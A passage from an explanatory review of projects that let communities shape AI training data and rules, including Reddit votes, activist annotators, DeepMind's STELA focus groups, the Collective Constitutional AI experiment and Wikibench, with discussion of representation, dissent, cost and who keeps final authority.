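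Giving a reward model the subreddit's name improved its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the name is redundant when the question already reveals which subreddit it came from, and they found that the community model's advantage was smaller in such cases.

The people who voted were rating comments for other readers. They did not choose to train a model or decide what a vote should mean. The project changed a model's behaviour, but it provides no basis for claiming that the model represents the communities with their consent.

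*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) presents a method that learns from a community's ordinary behaviour instead of preference comparisons. The method misses silent readers and former members, and it may pick up the values of whoever holds power in the group. It also reproduces the community's harmful norms. The paper recommends telling communities how their data are used and giving them ways to respond and, where feasible, to opt out.

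### Activists who judge online comments

In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) created CADE, a set of 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities whom the public had condemned for their conduct or, in one case, for being cast in a film. They recruited annotators with a stake in the subject. The 57 unpaid annotators were 17 activists against online discrimination, 30 students and 10 researchers. They judged whether each comment attacked or defended the celebrity and rated how unacceptable the comment was from 1 to 4.

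The annotators heard about the project's aims beforehand. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about the process and possible uses of the data, and students and activists could discuss the early results in focus groups. But the researchers had already chosen the celebrities, the news videos and the rating scheme, so the annotators could only advise on the project.

Activists gave an average unacceptability rating of 2.09 and students 2.02, a smaller gap than the one between women (2.07) and men (1.96). The activists' overall standard was therefore not sharply different from the students', although the two groups differed more on particular celebrities.

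Lo and colleagues asked six existing language models to rate the comments, without training any themselves, and found that the models matched activists' majority ratings least well. The activists' majority is an unreliable standard because each comment had fewer than two activist ratings on average, compared with about three from students. However, this can't fully explain the result, because researchers gave even fewer ratings.

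Recruiting activists also does not settle whom they represent. Most of the annotators were white and Italian, and Lo and colleagues acknowledge that most did not share the celebrities' social backgrounds. The annotators had followed such controversies mainly as spectators.

### Focus groups that supply rules

*STELA*, a Google DeepMind project (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. They could explain their judgments and influence some of the topics.

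The process had four stages:

1. Experts listed kinds of harmful speech about each group. A language model generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous examples.
2. Participants rated the chatbot's replies, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. The first session for each group also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the next session.
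3. Two researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules. For example, a complaint that a reply sounded judgmental and mean became a rule against being rude or judgmental.
4. Experts checked that the wording was faithful to what participants had said.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot replied that, after five years in industry, the user no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it could not tell and refer the user to someone who could. Comments like this led to a rule against assuming anything users have not said about themselves.

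The researchers sorted these rules and those of three developers by subject. Impartiality made up 21% of the entries for STELA, 4% for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and none for Claude or Llama 2. Avoiding harm made up 11% of STELA's entries and 30% to 73% of the developers'. The choice of examples may partly explain this difference, because the researchers had left out the most toxic conversations, which gave participants less reason to ask for rules against them.

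Nobody trained a model on the STELA rules, so their effect on behaviour is unknown. Bergman and colleagues say the process was not fully participatory, because participants did not propose the rules or fully control the materials.

Two projects gave participants more say over the criteria. In *CALMA* (2025), members of two populations worked out through dialogue which qualities an answer should have, instead of applying a list from researchers. A developer would still have to build these criteria into training. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test of healthcare chatbots for which community members and specialists developed the categories and judgments together. Samiksha evaluates models but does not train them.

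### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company did not track it, and they excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.

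Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

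A program then divided the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, without using demographic categories. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by its *group-aware consensus*:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The consensus score multiplies the share of people who agree with a statement in one group by the share who agree in the other. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, the statement scores 0.57. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, so this one would have been dropped even though 83% of all participants agree with it. They chose the cutoff so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution.

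A majority was not enough to approve a statement, and either opinion group could block one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore oversimplifies the process by describing it as a kind of majority rule.

After merging similar statements, the researchers rewrote each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." A language model used these instructions to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices served as training data for the Public model. This model and a Standard model, which used Anthropic's constitution, learned helpfulness from the same human feedback. The people who wrote the rules therefore did not replace the annotators who supplied that feedback.

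### What changed in the public's model

The two models had the same data, settings and random seeds, and differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
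|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The Public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, the stereotype test that Elle later used on reward models. When human annotators compared how harmless the models were, the scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label this scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

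On political survey questions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion. Rules from the public moved the model further from the public's own opinions, which makes sense if people want a chatbot to be impartial on questions where they take sides themselves. The Public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

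This experiment is the best evidence in these cases that public input can change a chatbot's behaviour, because it held everything else constant. But it compares only one public constitution with one company constitution, so it shows an effect of the text rather than of who wrote it. A company that wrote rules stressing impartiality and accessibility might get the same reduction in bias.

Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) still described this as an open question for models trained on constitutions. A principle can therefore win the vote and have little effect on the model.

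### Wikipedia editors who define the labels

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave Wikipedia editors more control over a dataset for testing programs that flag damaging edits. Under an earlier system, one volunteer labelled each edit alone. The new tool let editors choose the edits, label them during their normal work and discuss the results. Twelve editors used it for a week and assembled 757 edits.

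Each edit has a primary label for the group and individual labels, which only the people who gave them can change. Anyone can change the primary label, but Wikipedia's custom is to discuss disagreements instead of counting votes. The dataset keeps both kinds of label, so dissenting labels remain after the group agrees on a primary one.

The editors soon did more than label edits. They disagreed about an edit that added links to a passage already full of them, and realised they had no common definition of damage. After discussion, they rewrote the researchers' definition and made "not damaging" the default for an edit that leaves an article neither better nor worse. They also excluded edits that administrators had hidden from the public, because they wanted everyone to be able to inspect the data. Finally, they stated in writing that any use on Wikipedia outside the project should first have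 strong consensus.

To check the labels, the researchers asked five other editors to judge 33 edits on which the old and new systems disagreed. These editors mostly agreed with the new labels.

Kuo and colleagues' dataset reversed a comparison between two existing models, though they trained none themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had developed a program called Revert-Risk to replace an older one, ORES. Its developers tested how well each program predicted whether editors had undone an edit, and Revert-Risk did better. On the editors' labels in the dataset, ORES gave a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk.

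This is probably because people undo edits for many reasons. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an edit that repaired vandalism, because the vandal had kept undoing it. The community's definition of damage therefore affected which model looked better. The sample was not representative of all Wikipedia edits, so the two percentages may not hold across the site.

### Control over Māori speech recordings

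Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, collected recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and used them to train speech recognition. It kept control over how others could use the recordings. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and allows only uses that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people.

The data were recordings and transcripts, not preferences between chatbot answers. The project shows that a community organisation can keep control of data and still build a working model, but not how the same control would affect a reward model.

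### Control and trained models compared

| Case | What the people concerned controlled | Model trained | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, Reddit | Nothing beyond their votes | Yes | Answers fitted forums somewhat better |
| Lo and colleagues, activists | Judgments, with a chance to comment | No | None on training |
| Bergman and colleagues, focus groups | Judgments and some topics | No | None on training |
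| Huang and colleagues, public constitution | Proposed rules and votes on them | Yes | Less social bias |
| Kuo and colleagues, Wikipedia | Examples, definitions, disputes and some uses | No | Reversed the ranking of two models |
| Te Hiku Media, speech | Collection and licensing | Yes, for speech | No comparison with outside control |

None of these projects both gave a community control over definitions and disputes and trained a chatbot on the resulting data. The chatbot experiments therefore provide evidence about the effects of forum votes and public rules, but little about the effects of fuller control.

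Changes in legitimacy also need evidence separate from changes in behaviour. If the American public had written the same constitution as Anthropic, the model would have behaved the same way, but people might have had more reason to accept it. The Reddit model, by contrast, adapted to communities without their agreement. Wikibench has the most direct evidence on acceptance, because its participants said in interviews that they valued the discussions and the open data. But there were only 12 participants, all volunteers, and most of Wikipedia's editors and readers had no say.

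### Who speaks for a community

In most of these projects, the researchers decided who counted as a member of the community. STELA grouped people by one demographic category at a time, so a Latina participant could take part in the women's group or the Latino group, but no group was specifically for Latinas. On Reddit, anyone who votes can influence a forum's apparent preferences, including visitors who do not share its aims.

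Whom a sample needs to represent depends on whom the decision affects. A sample of American adults may reasonably represent Americans, but Anthropic's models also have users in other countries. Huang and colleagues say that their participants cannot represent everyone affected, and they chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. This protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether disabled people, for instance, supported the rule about accessibility.

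One way to choose representatives is by lottery, as in the sortition experiment. This works better for a national public than for a forum or a language community, where people may disagree about who is a member.

### Dissent inside a community

Earlier evidence showed that people with the same demographic label often disagree. Projects in which a community governed its data had to decide who could settle these disagreements, and each decided differently.

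Kumar and colleagues added up votes, and they acknowledge that this treats each subreddit as having one set of preferences. People who lose the votes can start another forum, and some subreddits began that way. But a model trained on the original forum then learns even less about their preferences.

STELA did not ask its participants to agree. A rule went into the final set even if only one of the two researchers had identified it in the discussion. This protects unusual concerns, but a rule attributed to a community could come from one person's remark, and the rule itself does not show how many people supported it.

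The Polis method protects dissenters only if they vote together often enough to form an opinion group. Suppose 10% of all participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If they make up 10% of each of the two groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. If they all belong to the smaller group, which had 386 members while the larger had 708, it scores about 0.717 and narrowly fails. The same number of objectors may or may not block a rule, depending on how they voted on other statements.

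Discussion can resolve misunderstandings that no formula would detect. One Wikibench editor saw nothing wrong with an added photograph until a colleague from Singapore pointed out that it showed a company logo and violated copyright. Discussion can also favour confident or senior people. Another participant worried that if the "big guys" took one position, the "small guys" might follow.

Communities can also agree on something that harms outsiders or their own members. Bergman and colleagues think experts may sometimes need to correct community rules that conflict with human rights. A community can still have authority when the law limits what it may decide, just as a legislature can. But if experts can change any rule they dislike, participants are only supplying evidence for the experts' decisions.

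### Cost

Deliberation takes time that communities may not have. Kuo and colleagues offered each editor $150, or $1,800 in total. That comes to about $2.40 per edit, excluding software and the researchers' time. This is within Lambert's price range for an ordinary human comparison, but a reward model needs many thousands of comparisons. Several Wikipedia editors refused payment because they saw the work as part of their volunteering. Their unpaid work, like that on CADE, makes the cost look lower than it would be elsewhere.

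Writing rules is cheaper because a language model can apply one constitution to any number of answers. STELA paid its participants about $6,600 in total, not counting experts and moderators. But communities have less control under this method. People who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased can disagree about whether a particular answer is, and the language model makes that judgment. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict.

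A developer could combine the two approaches by asking a community to write the rules and then judge only the cases where it is unclear whether the model has applied them correctly. This would focus people's time on the cases where their judgment most affects the outcome, though someone would have to decide which cases are unclear.

### Who keeps the final decision

In the constitution project, researchers chose the starting statements, removed most of the submissions, set the cutoff and worded the final principles. They tried to limit their own influence by setting moderation criteria in advance and having several people merge the statements independently, and they published the votes. Those steps make the process easier to check, but they do not give participants the power to object.

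Coyne sees Collective Constitutional AI as a mixture of authority and evidence. Coyne's conditions for authority would require Anthropic to accept the public's verdict even where the company disagreed. Anthropic told participants that it would use their rules to train a chatbot, and it did, but training an experimental model does not commit a company to using the same rules in its products.

A company that advertises public control but keeps the decisions for itself may also appear to shift responsibility for harm onto the public, which Coyne compares to laundering. Even sharing real authority with annotators can make it harder to say who should be held responsible for a bad result, which is one argument for leaving some decisions with the developer.

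Ownership lets a community refuse access to its data through a restrictive licence, which consultation alone does not. The Wikipedia editors could ask others not to use their dataset without consensus, but the data are public and the editors cannot enforce their request. The power to refuse matters most when the data are hard to replace, such as recordings of a language with few speakers. A community that withheld its preferences between chatbot answers would have less leverage, because a developer could hire other annotators or use a language model to imitate the community.
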